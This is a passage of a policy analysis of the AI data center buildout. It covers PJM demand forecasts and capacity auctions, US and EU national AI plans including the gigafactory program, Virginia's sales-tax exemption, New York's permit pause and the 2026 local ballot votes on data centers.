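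PJM compared the large loads that utilities had forecast for summer 2025 with those that appeared, and found errors in both directions. Lahvis and colleagues report that actual demand was 14 percent above the forecast around Chicago and 12 percent above it in Dominion's territory in Virginia. It was 12 percent below the forecast in one New Jersey zone and 2 percent below in the zone of American Electric Power (AEP), a large midwestern utility. In three other zones, none of the forecast load arrived.

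This is a weak test of the long-range forecasts, since many data centers due in a given summer are already under construction the year before. PJM expects peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 222 in 2036, and it can't yet check most of that growth. From one annual forecast to the next, it lowered its near-term demand figures by about 3 percent and raised its 2040 figure by 8 percent.

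An overly high forecast can also help create the demand it predicts. If PJM orders transmission lines for data centers that don't come, some places will have spare power, which developers look for. Regulators there will have good reason to welcome new customers who can share the cost. In *Power Couple?*, Gui and Dai (2026) use a mathematical model to show that adding renewable power for AI can lead a developer to build more computation-intensive systems. This gives a reason to doubt that demand is independent of what planners build, although the model doesn't test what happened on PJM's grid.

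So far the auctions have led to little building. New and upgraded capacity fell from 2,668 megawatts to 774 and then 525 over three auctions, according to Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. Gas projects take an average of 7.4 years to get from application to connection agreement, according to a figure cited by Lahvis and colleagues, and a capacity price set for only one year gives investors little security. High prices may also keep demand below the forecast, since public anger over bills has helped opponents stop some data centers.

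### Who should bear the risk

PJM's chief executive, David Mills, attributes the high prices to demand growing faster than supply. PJM wants to speed up new connections and buy extra capacity in a special "backstop" auction. It filed the plan with FERC in August 2026, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*. PJM said the plan's success depends on states protecting retail customers from cost shifts.

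Bowring thinks PJM is "continuing to act like it's business as usual." He wants PJM to take new data centers out of the main auction. Otherwise, he argues, other customers will pay if an expected data center or the plant meant to supply it is never built. In November 2025 the monitor asked FERC to make PJM stop connecting data centers it couldn't supply, according to Canary Media.

The region's governors have focused on prices and on who pays. According to Charles River Associates' *Grid Under Pressure*, their January 2026 statement with the White House called for a backstop auction with 15-year contracts, with the costs going first to utilities with data centers. State consumer advocates take a position close to the monitor's. Joint Consumer Advocates (2026) told PJM that its market was designed for gradual growth and that households were paying for "extraordinary data center load."

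The Data Center Coalition, which includes Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, opposed proposals to make data centers supply their own power or accept power cuts at peak times. Yet in March 2026 several of the same companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases that data centers cause. Perhaps they are willing to pay more but not to wait for a new power plant or risk an interruption. Bowring says they can't keep the pledge under PJM's current rules, because data center demand in a single auction raises the price for everyone.

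PJM plans for the demand it expects, FERC judges whether wholesale rates are fair, and the states oversee power plants and retail bills. None of them is responsible for deciding how many data centers the region should have. Even a perfect demand forecast would give only a rough idea of how much computing capacity was coming, and it would not show how that capacity would be used.

### Getting developers to show what they will build

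PJM now counts a new load of at least 50 megawatts as firm only if the developer has made a financial commitment and has also committed to construction, electric service or a long-term supply. It may leave projects that don't meet this test out of the forecast it uses for auctions. Deposits discourage casual requests, but a developer with billions to spend may still pay more than one to keep several sites available.

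Minimum payments are a stronger test of whether requests for power represent real projects. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators approved a tariff for new data centers served by AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, a large data center must pay for at least 85 percent of the power it reserves. AEP Ohio then reported that requests had dropped from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13. Some of the withdrawn requests may have been speculative, and some may have been for real projects that moved to another utility. Telling them apart would require comparing developers' requests across the whole region.

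Interruptible service lowers the cost of forecast errors, but it doesn't help PJM predict how many data centers will come. If a data center agrees to switch off when power is short, PJM doesn't need to buy capacity for it, and in the example above the price stays at $440. In 2025 PJM dropped an early version that its members widely opposed, according to Utility Dive. Its board returned to the idea in July 2026, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*.

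The market monitor's proposal is the most likely to reveal the true total. *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (Monitoring Analytics, 2026) would require new data centers of 5 megawatts or more to sign 15-year contracts with new power plants or bid for such contracts in a separate auction. Those that did neither could have their power cut in a shortage. PJM would no longer forecast this demand, because developers would state it and pay for it. A developer who had asked four utilities for the same gigawatt would be unlikely to commit to four 15-year contracts.

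PJM's backstop plan would provide less information if PJM bought about 6.8 gigawatts, the shortfall from the last auction, as its staff suggested, because that figure comes from the same forecast whose accuracy is in doubt.

However, the monitor's contracts would also make the total harder to change. A developer can withdraw a request at little cost, but would have to pay to leave a 15-year contract, and the new plant might run for decades after that. The contracts are probably still better than making households pay for plants that nobody needs, but PJM would learn the total only as companies committed to it.

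By late 2026, consumer advocates and the monitor had asked PJM to postpone the December auction until it removed data centers from its demand forecast, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*. They said that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. They may have asked for such a large cut to the forecast because, by the arithmetic above, a modest one would probably have left the price at the cap.

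### Nuclear contracts that outlast the chips

Some technology companies have voluntarily made long commitments to buy power. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (not the one destroyed in the 1979 accident). The owner, Constellation, had closed the reactor in 2019 because it was losing money, and planned to spend $1.6 billion on restarting it. In 2025 Amazon signed a contract to buy up to 1,920 megawatts until 2042 from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, also in Pennsylvania.

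Power purchase agreements are long-term contracts between an electricity producer and a buyer. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026) distinguishes agreements that deliver power to the buyer from "virtual" ones, which settle payments and carbon accounts while the power flows elsewhere. Whether a contract adds supply matters more to PJM's other customers. The Three Mile Island reactor can produce 835 megawatts, more than all the new and upgraded capacity in PJM's latest auction. A contract with a reactor that is already running adds little unless it pays for an upgrade or prevents a closure.

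Like Anthropic's 20-year power agreements, Microsoft's contract could outlast several generations of chips, but it doesn't require the company to keep running AI for that long. If Microsoft paid $100 per megawatt-hour and could resell the power for only $60, it would lose about $260 million a year on the reactor's output of about 6.6 million megawatt-hours. That is a small loss for a company of its size, and if electricity prices rose above $100, Microsoft could resell the power at a profit.

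## National AI plans in the United States and the European Union

Unlike the regulators in Louisiana and the planners at PJM, a national government can't fairly say that the course of AI is somebody else's responsibility. In January 2025, President Trump made American dominance in AI official policy. Less than three weeks later, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised Europe a group of very large computing centers. If these were real decisions about the course of AI, political leaders chose it openly, and the contracts and power plants are only ways of carrying out that choice.

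President Kennedy's moon speech sets a realistic standard for what counts as a decision. In May 1961 he asked Congress to commit to a landing before the end of the decade, at an extra cost of $7 billion to $9 billion over the first five years. He said the burden would be heavy and that, if the country wasn't prepared to bear it, Congress should decide against it that year. Congress approved the money. Nobody compared every alternative, which Lindblom thought impossible, but legislators knew roughly what they were agreeing to and could have refused. Stating an aim requires much less, and Etzioni thought American energy policy still amounted to no more than that in 1974.

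### What Trump changed in January 2025

In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Three days later he issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which set out his own policy to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance", as quoted in Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. His advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

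An entry in an OECD policy database (2026) describes the order as a "fundamental reorientation" of federal policy, away from managing risks and toward removing regulatory barriers. A national contact point supplied the entry, so it may partly reflect the administration's own view, but the description seems fair. An elected president made a clear choice about rules, and voters had some notice of it, because the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order.

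The order did much less to settle how much AI infrastructure the country should have. It applied mainly to government agencies, according to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*, and it didn't require any company to build anything. Biden had also wanted more data centers. Six days before leaving office, he signed an order to develop AI infrastructure, which Trump left in force until July. The two presidents disagreed about safeguards and clean power, but neither asked the public to choose between a large buildout and a small one.

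### An action plan without a number

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Officials had invited public comments and received more than 10,000, a wider debate than most executive policies get. The plan recommends more than 90 federal actions, such as easing permits for data centers, keeping existing power plants open and selling American AI systems abroad. It compares competition over AI to the space race.

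Unlike Kennedy's speech, the plan has no target for computing capacity and no total cost, and it doesn't compare a fast buildout with a slower one. One reason may be that private companies were expected to pay, so the Treasury had no costs to present to Congress. But the public still pays for part of the buildout, for example through capacity prices on PJM's grid.

In the summer of 2025, Congress voted on two AI policies as part of a large tax and spending bill. The House version would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. The final act, which passed the Senate 51 to 50 and the House 218 to 214, made permanent a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it.

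That deduction helps data centers only a little. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that it is worth $61 million to a 100-megawatt data center, or around 0.6 percent of the center's lifetime value of about $10 billion. The act changed taxes for every business that buys machinery, and few of the legislators who voted for it are likely to have thought they were deciding the course of AI.

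In 2025, the Senate rejected the administration's attempt to restrict state AI laws, in the clearest vote in Congress on AI regulation that year. In December, Trump pursued the same goal by executive order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Trump's remarks in the autumn of 2026 suggest that his position on AI rules could still change, though they concern how to supervise AI rather than how much of it to build. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose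 any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

A president makes this kind of policy openly and can reverse it in a day, as Trump did with Biden's. The commitments made by companies, utilities and their regulators are more expensive to undo. Anthropic's computing payments stretch to 2045, and Entergy's gas plants could run even longer.

### The race with China

Defenders of a fast buildout usually argue that the alternative is to let China win. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make this case in detail. They argue that a government can tax and inspect AI data centers on its soil, and influence who uses them and for what. If authoritarian states get ahead, they can use AI for repression at home and military dominance abroad. Such states are also more likely to hide failures, which raises the risk of a catastrophic accident. A comfortable lead for democracies makes everyone safer, because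 a close race tempts democracies to cut corners on safety.

On this view, American leaders had little choice about the direction. Competition with China gave them a reason to build more than China did, but it didn't determine how much more. By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025 and China had 14 percent. If China had doubled its computing every year while the United States added nothing, it would have needed nearly two and a half years to catch up. That isn't long, and nobody in government was proposing to add nothing. Still, the United States could have stayed ahead at a range of speeds, and officials could have put that choice to Congress.

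The ratio probably overstates American safety. China generates almost two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, its government can override local opposition, and a lead in chips doesn't guarantee an equal lead in models. But China was expected to make only 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, partly because American export controls restrict its access to advanced technology. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves say that democracies need a better relative position, which doesn't require the whole world to build faster.

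Even where the race leaves a single country with no good alternative, it doesn't follow that anyone chose the result. Two countries can be in the same position as the 50 regions in the earlier example. Each may be right to build because the other is building, though both would prefer a slower pace if they could trust each other to keep to it. An agreement with China would change this, but the Action Plan includes no assessment of that option.

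Governments also affect the pace through more routine decisions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. A typical large project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 42 in Germany. They attribute such gaps largely to "policy choices", which permit offices and grid operators often make. In Abilene, Texas, OpenAI's Stargate project received its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who argue for urgency, expect the "cumulative result of decisions around permitting reform and grid connections" to shape the contest between political systems.

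### How Europe arrived at seven gigafactories

Von der Leyen announced the European plan at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The Commission promised to mobilize €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*). These are data centers with several times as many AI chips as the EU's best public supercomputers, which will have up to 25,000. The Commission first spoke of four gigafactories, then up to five, and by July 2026 up to seven.

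To go ahead, the Commission needed to change the law governing the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers for the EU and participating countries. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) describes the change as "the only way to fulfil the political commitment" that von der Leyen had made in Paris. The Commission did no impact assessment, which would normally compare the proposal with other options, including doing nothing, because it considered the amendment too narrow to need one.

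The lack of a comparison of options was defensible for the amendment, which mostly gave an existing body a new task. But the announcement in Paris hadn't included one either, so the plan became law without one. Officials did consult governments, companies and investors, and they received 76 nonbinding replies when they asked potential gigafactory builders for ideas. People who hope to build something can give good advice on how to do it, but they are poor judges of whether the public should pay for it.

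In December 2025 the European Parliament approved the amendment by 604 votes to 37, with 18 abstentions (European Parliament, *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)*, 2025). Its members wanted to define a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced processors, but the treaty gave Parliament only a right to be consulted. National governments left the number out of the final law, and four of the seven planned sites need only 75,000 processors.

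The governments adopted the law unanimously by written procedure, in which ministers vote without meeting, between January 15 and 16, 2026. Ten countries, including France, Germany, Poland and Spain, attached a complaint, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026). They wrote that they fully supported the plan but were expected to make commitments within weeks without having seen drafts of the legal texts that would bind them.

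### What was settled before Dublin

EuroHPC JU invited bids for AI gigafactories on July 30, 2026. The announced total was €30 billion, with €10 billion in public money and €20 billion that the Commission hoped to attract from private investors, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the secured EU money at only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match.

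eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that four projects could each receive up to €500 million from the EU and three up to €1 billion, or €5 billion in all. Matching national money would bring the public total to €10 billion. If member states match the first €1 billion of EU money, about €2 billion is firm, or 7 percent of the headline figure. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains that most of the remaining public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

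A week before EU leaders met, the organizers postponed the main deadline for bids because member states needed more time to finish their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for the first of two lots moved from November 12, 2026, to February 4, 2027. Bids for the second lot were due on December 3.

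| | Settled by November 13, 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About €1 billion from the EU, with a national match expected | About €8 billion of public money and €20 billion of private money |
| Sites | A maximum of seven, four medium and three large | Every location and operator |
| Rules | Matching of EU money, European control of each project's lead company | The agreement for each site |
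| Chips | Letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm | Any purchase |

The rules were the firmest part of the EU plan. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) had been in force since January 20. Eighteen countries had joined the procurement, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. The letters of intent for chips mentioned by european.cloud (2026) are among the weaker kinds of commitment, as are OpenAI's letters with the Korean memory makers.

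EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI on November 13 in Dublin, 21 months after von der Leyen's announcement. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, had written in the invitation that such a discussion was "now needed". The leaders were due to hear from Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about the dangers of AI. According to Stanciuc, the agenda put competitiveness first, and a gigafactory plan was caught in a dispute over the next budget.

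The leaders met informally and spent part of the meeting on the war in Ukraine. A dispute over an envoy for peace talks had already overshadowed the meeting that morning, judging by Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026). Von der Leyen repeated the plan for seven sites and €30 billion, and said Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). She promised a financing proposal for the next meeting. Costa said leaders would return to AI in February 2027. The leaders could still have changed almost everything about the gigafactories except the legal framework, but they discussed how to pay for the plan rather than whether Europe needed it.

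### Arguments over speed and terms

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the European plan will probably steer capital into projects that take far longer than commercial ones. They estimate that by December 2025 OpenAI's site in Abilene was running about 100,000 advanced chips, while the Commission was still preparing its call for gigafactory proposals. All seven gigafactories together need at least 600,000 chips. They would cost €30 billion, about 5 percent of what America's biggest technology companies expect to spend on AI computing in 2026 alone.

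A critique in Social Europe argues that governments reduce the risk for investors and expand the grid, while technology companies and data center owners are well placed to take most of the profit. Its main example is a private project: Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, plans to invest up to €5.6 billion in a data center near Rostock in northern Germany. The first 240 megawatts would equal the average electricity use of about 600,000 households. The data center would create around 120 permanent jobs, or one for every €47 million invested. When grid capacity is scarce, somebody has to decide whether a data center, a housing development or a factory gets connected first. The essay describes this as a political question that officials often treat as a technical one, and calls for conditions on public money, such as open access to publicly funded computing for universities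 and small firms.

Some of those conditions are already in the plan. Public bodies will mostly pay by buying computing time, which they can pass on to researchers and start-ups. The Rostock project has no such obligation, although it alone would be worth almost a fifth of the gigafactory program. The two critiques differ on what governments should do, but both accept that Europe should build, and the essayist says so outright. Dependence on American cloud companies is a serious reason to build, especially since European officials fear that foreign governments could use it against them.

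### Decisions carried out and decisions replaced

In the United States, one of Etzioni's two descriptions fits federal restraint of AI and the other fits computing capacity. Trump made a fundamental decision that the federal government would stop restraining AI, and the order speeding up permits and the campaign against state laws are small steps that carry it out. Computing capacity grew through small steps without a fundamental decision. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $200 billion on capital projects in 2024, and construction at Abilene began that summer. The companies behind Stargate announced their plan two days before Trump signed the order setting out his decision. In 2026 the biggest technology companies were on course to spend about $670 billion on AI computing, and nobody in the federal government had chosen that amount over a lower one.

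Ratifying is also a way of choosing, and Trump is responsible for having welcomed the buildout. He stood beside the Stargate companies at the White House, knew that they meant to build on an enormous scale, and could have kept Biden's safeguards. But he welcomed only a general direction and a few large announcements, and neither he nor Congress ever had a total to accept or reject.

In the European Union, government acted before companies did, so its leaders can't have been ratifying a gigafactory program that business had already begun. Their belief that Europe needed one came largely from watching the United States and China, and officials justified the plan by citing those countries' lead. The EU then took a series of small steps instead of making one fundamental decision. Von der Leyen promised the gigafactories, her officials treated the promise as settled, and the votes that followed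 were about the legal means of keeping it.

Europe can still make the decision properly, because the next long-term budget requires the agreement of every national government and the consent of Parliament. Gigafactories will have to compete with other uses of that money, but they will be a small item in a very large budget, and leaders may approve them without looking closely. The choice will also narrow once EuroHPC JU signs agreements for particular sites. In guidance written before the call, EuroHPC JU told governments that the winners would have to complete every funded phase, and that it foresaw no point between those phases at which anyone could decide to stop.

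## State tax breaks, moratoria and local votes on data centers

American states were subsidizing data centers years before the federal government decided to speed up AI. Virginia has exempted data center equipment from sales tax since 2010, which saved operators about $1.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. Opposition grew much stronger in 2026. New York's governor suspended state permits for large new data centers in July, and on November 3 voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local contests. Most of these refusals, like the earlier approvals, were local decisions, and nobody planned what either would add up to.

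### How one law became a $1.9 billion tax break

To use Virginia's exemption, an operator signs an agreement with the state's economic development agency that sets minimums for investment and new jobs. The operator then pays no sales tax on servers, the software that runs them, cooling equipment or backup generators, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). In fiscal 2025, operators saved about 5.9 percent of what they spent on exempt equipment. The exemption also covers replacements, so at that rate a company that buys $1 billion of servers in 2025 and spends another $1 billion replacing them in 2030 would save about $59 million each time, without legislators voting on either purchase. The exemption lasts until 2035, but operators that invest and hire enough can keep it until 2040 or 2050, according to the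 law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

| Fiscal year | Cost | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $56.6 million | Forecast from 2016 |
| 2024 | About $1.0 billion | Legislature's auditor, state tax only |
| 2024 | $1.29 billion | Operators' reports, state and local tax |
| 2025 | $1.94 billion | Operators' reports, state and local tax |
| 2027 | $1.3 billion | Forecast by state finance staff |
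| 2028 | $1.35 billion | Forecast by state finance staff |

The exemption's cost in 2025 was about 34 times the 2016 forecast quoted by the Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia group that criticizes the exemption, but that forecast was for 2021. The institute also says the cost grew to 900 times the original estimate, which doesn't fit these numbers. JLARC, the legislature's audit commission, attributes the rise in its own estimates to both better data and the industry's growth.

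The latest forecasts, reported by Virginia Business, may also be too low. Even if they exclude local taxes, as JLARC does, the comparable cost in 2025 was probably around $1.5 billion, so the state would be expecting the cost to fall while operators were investing more than ever.

For years, officials didn't know how much operators spent on replacing equipment. In 2021 Virginia's legislature required every operator in the program to report its spending each year. The state doesn't check these reports, but they gave legislators a total to debate. In 2026 the state Senate proposed ending the exemption in 2027, eight years early. After a long budget dispute, the two chambers kept it and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). Legislators expect the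 tax to raise $1.2 billion over two years, or about $600 million a year, which is less than a third of what operators saved through the exemption in 2025.

### Whether the tax break pays for itself

Virginia's development agency estimates that data center investments from fiscal 2024 and 2025 will bring in $5.35 billion of state and local taxes over five years, compared with $3.23 billion lost to the sales tax exemption. Localities would receive $3.6 billion of that revenue and the state $1.7 billion. A county that approves a data center therefore gets most of the tax revenue, while the state bears most of the cost of the exemption.

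The estimate depends on how many data centers would have come to Virginia without the exemption. In 2019 JLARC put the share at 10 percent. If all of them had come anyway, governments would have collected the $5.35 billion plus the $3.23 billion of sales tax, or $8.58 billion. With the exemption they keep a net $2.11 billion, about 25 percent of that. So the exemption pays for itself if less than about a quarter of the investment would have come without it. JLARC's 2019 estimate is well below that, and in a more recent analysis JLARC put the share at zero.

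However, JLARC attributed the exemption's influence to competition between states. If most of the investment Virginia attracted would otherwise have gone to Ohio or Georgia, Virginia's gain is largely another state's loss. Each state may be right to offer an exemption because the others do, but if all the states ended theirs together, most of the data centers would probably still be built and would pay the tax. The 50 regions that each approved a project faced the same problem.

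### New York's pause

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026, pausing state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the pause applies to applications that the state had not yet judged complete. Local governments can still issue their own permits.

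Hochul's staff described the pause as lasting up to a year, but the order has no fixed end date, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause ends when a state agency finishes studying how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. New York was the first state to impose such a moratorium. Requests to connect data centers to its grid had reached nearly 12 gigawatts by May, more than 8 of which had arrived in 2025.

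The study requires officials to consider the state's whole industry together, which the Louisiana commissioners never had to do for Meta's ten plants. But it covers how to build data centers, and the pause is meant to be temporary. Governor Kathy Hochul's office promised in *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* to lift the moratorium once the state has finished its standards. Hochul also wants to repeal New York's sales-tax exemptions for very large data centers.

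Unusually, the order distinguishes between uses of computing. It exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI, the state's research consortium. A university can therefore build a large computing center for AI research while a cloud company has to wait.

New York's legislature had passed a broader bill on June 4. It defines a data center as anything with a peak demand of at least 1 megawatt, and would add rules on renewable energy, labor and public hearings. The bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision at the start of September (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). Business groups warned that the governor's pause could harm the state's economy (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*).

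### The votes of November 3

CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or supported them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

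The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments, including data centers. Rejecting a review requirement is a weaker endorsement than voting for a data center.

Of the 27 measures that passed, 17 were full or partial bans. Three towns or counties in Maine adopted six-month moratoria. Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory, and four of the others concerned parcels in Wilmington, Ohio. Voters had also favored limits in all six local contests held earlier in the year.

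The places that voted don't represent the country. As of September, 31 of the year's 38 measures had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*). A town usually votes only if enough residents already dislike a project to collect the signatures. In Bloomington Township, Illinois, a meeting of just over 100 residents was enough to put an advisory moratorium on the ballot (WGLT, 2026). The results are good evidence that opponents win when they force a vote, but not of how a town without a petition would have voted.

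### What the measures asked

Ballotpedia's summaries describe measures about land, electricity, water and money. In Grove City, Ohio, a development now needs voters' approval if it would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The rule covers data centers, but it would also cover a large enough warehouse complex. Perry, Ohio, now requires developers of very large data centers to provide financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to add data centers to the permitted uses of one valley.

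Janesville, Wisconsin, must now hold a vote before it approves any project of more than $450 million on undeveloped parts of a former industrial site, where a developer had proposed an $8 billion data center, according to Ballotpedia. The requirement depends only on a project's cost, so it also covers projects other than data centers on that land.

Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had already passed a measure in April that requires their approval for any large new tax incremental district, an arrangement that lets a city pay for a project's roads and pipes out of the extra property tax the project later brings in. *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) described the vote as the first of its kind, and Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* gives the result as 66 to 34 percent. The measure restricts only future projects,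 so it does not apply to the $15 billion campus that OpenAI and Oracle planned to operate there, which was covered by an agreement the city had made with the developer the previous August.

Several Ohio cities, including Conneaut and Defiance, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The bans would stop a large data center whether it was for video streaming or AI, but would still allow a smaller one to run the most advanced models.

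### Whether people were voting on AI

Some people may have used the data center measures to vote against AI. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and noise among voters' worries. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) argues that data centers have become a stand-in for AI because they are its most visible part, and that people who fear for their jobs have few other ways to object.

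In October 2026, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, Trapnell reports. The ban would cover the whole state, so supporting it goes beyond objecting to a data center next door. In September 2025, only 44 percent of Americans polled said they would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). Both questions were about construction, so someone who worries about electricity bills and someone who wants AI research to stop could give the same answer.

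Most of the successful measures were bans. If people objected only to costs, there would probably be more measures like Perry's, which make the developer provide guarantees. Residents may object to data centers on any terms, or they may not trust developers to keep their promises, or a ban may simply be easier to write. To separate these motives, a pollster could ask people whether they would accept a data center that paid for its own power plant and used no local water. Those who still refused would probably have reasons beyond cost.

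### How much opposition has stopped

In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch figures that Brookings cites. That was about as many projects as in all of 2025. *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers* (Quaglione, 2026) reports that projects worth at least $85 billion were canceled over three years. The two numbers aren't comparable, because a delayed project may still open and neither article explains how the projects were counted.

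Counting delayed projects at full value, as if they had been blocked, can greatly exaggerate the loss. The Carnegie report's figures imply that a one-year delay costs a data center only 5 or 6 percent of its lifetime value.

The choice of what to count matters just as much. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the development halted by New York's order at $10 billion. But if all 12 gigawatts of requests in New York were for real projects, those projects would cost $420 billion at the industry benchmark of $35 billion per gigawatt. Many of the requests are probably speculative, as they are on PJM's grid, so the true figure must be much lower. Developers who apply in several places for one campus could also have some applications counted as failures and still build everything they wanted.

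### Where refused projects go

Virginia's experience suggests that developers can easily move data center projects between states. If JLARC was right that an exemption worth about 6 percent of equipment costs attracted 90 percent of the investment, a ban should be more than enough to send a project elsewhere. But that estimate dates from 2019, when power was easier to find. By 2026, a developer who lost a site with a grid connection might have had to wait years for another.

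To confirm that a refusal moved a project elsewhere, a researcher would have to follow the same developer, customer and power request from one town to the next. Neither Brookings nor Quaglione reports where the blocked projects went, so their figures don't measure how much computing capacity the country lost.

As more towns refuse data centers, the main effect could shift from moving projects to stopping them. Suppose a developer needs one site and can try five towns. If each town independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing, all five refuse about 3 percent of the time, so refusals mostly affect where the data center goes. If each has a 90 percent chance, all five refuse 59 percent of the time, and most projects fail. In 2026, local votes through November 3 went against data centers in 46 of 47 contests, but only a few dozen places voted, in a country with tens of thousands of towns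 and townships. The votes alone therefore probably had little effect on national construction, although they may have discouraged developers and councils elsewhere.

National spending on AI computing also kept growing in 2026. Companies might have spent more without the opposition, but shortages of power and chips limited their spending too, and it would be hard to separate these causes.

If refusals do become common, they could produce a result nobody chose, just as approvals can. Suppose 50 towns can each accept one data center. Hosting one costs a town 2 more than it gains locally, but each data center gives every town, including the host, a benefit of 0.1, perhaps through cheaper services or federal tax revenue. A town that accepts alone loses 1.9, so each refuses and gains nothing. If all 50 accepted, each would gain 50 × 0.1 − 2 = 3. Real towns may resemble this example or the earlier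 one, where everybody approved and everybody lost. Which one they resemble depends on how much the benefits and costs of AI spread beyond the host, and a town council can't tell that from the application it is reviewing.

### Local government as an obstacle or a check

Supporters of data centers point first to money and jobs. Virginia's development agency credits the companies in its program with 9,395 direct jobs and another 22,107 jobs that depend on them. By its figures, the tax break cost about $207,000 per direct job in fiscal 2025, or $62,000 per job if both kinds are counted, before counting the tax revenue that data centers bring in.

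Quaglione argues more broadly that markets are good at pricing the cost of doing something but bad at pricing the cost of failing to do it. His examples are America's delayed investment in energy security after the 1970s and its dependence on China for rare-earth minerals after a California mine cut back. The comparison is weaker for AI computing because the United States already has a large lead. He would offer companies loans, tax breaks or faster permits on the condition that they pay for grid improvements, manage their water use and share some of the returns.

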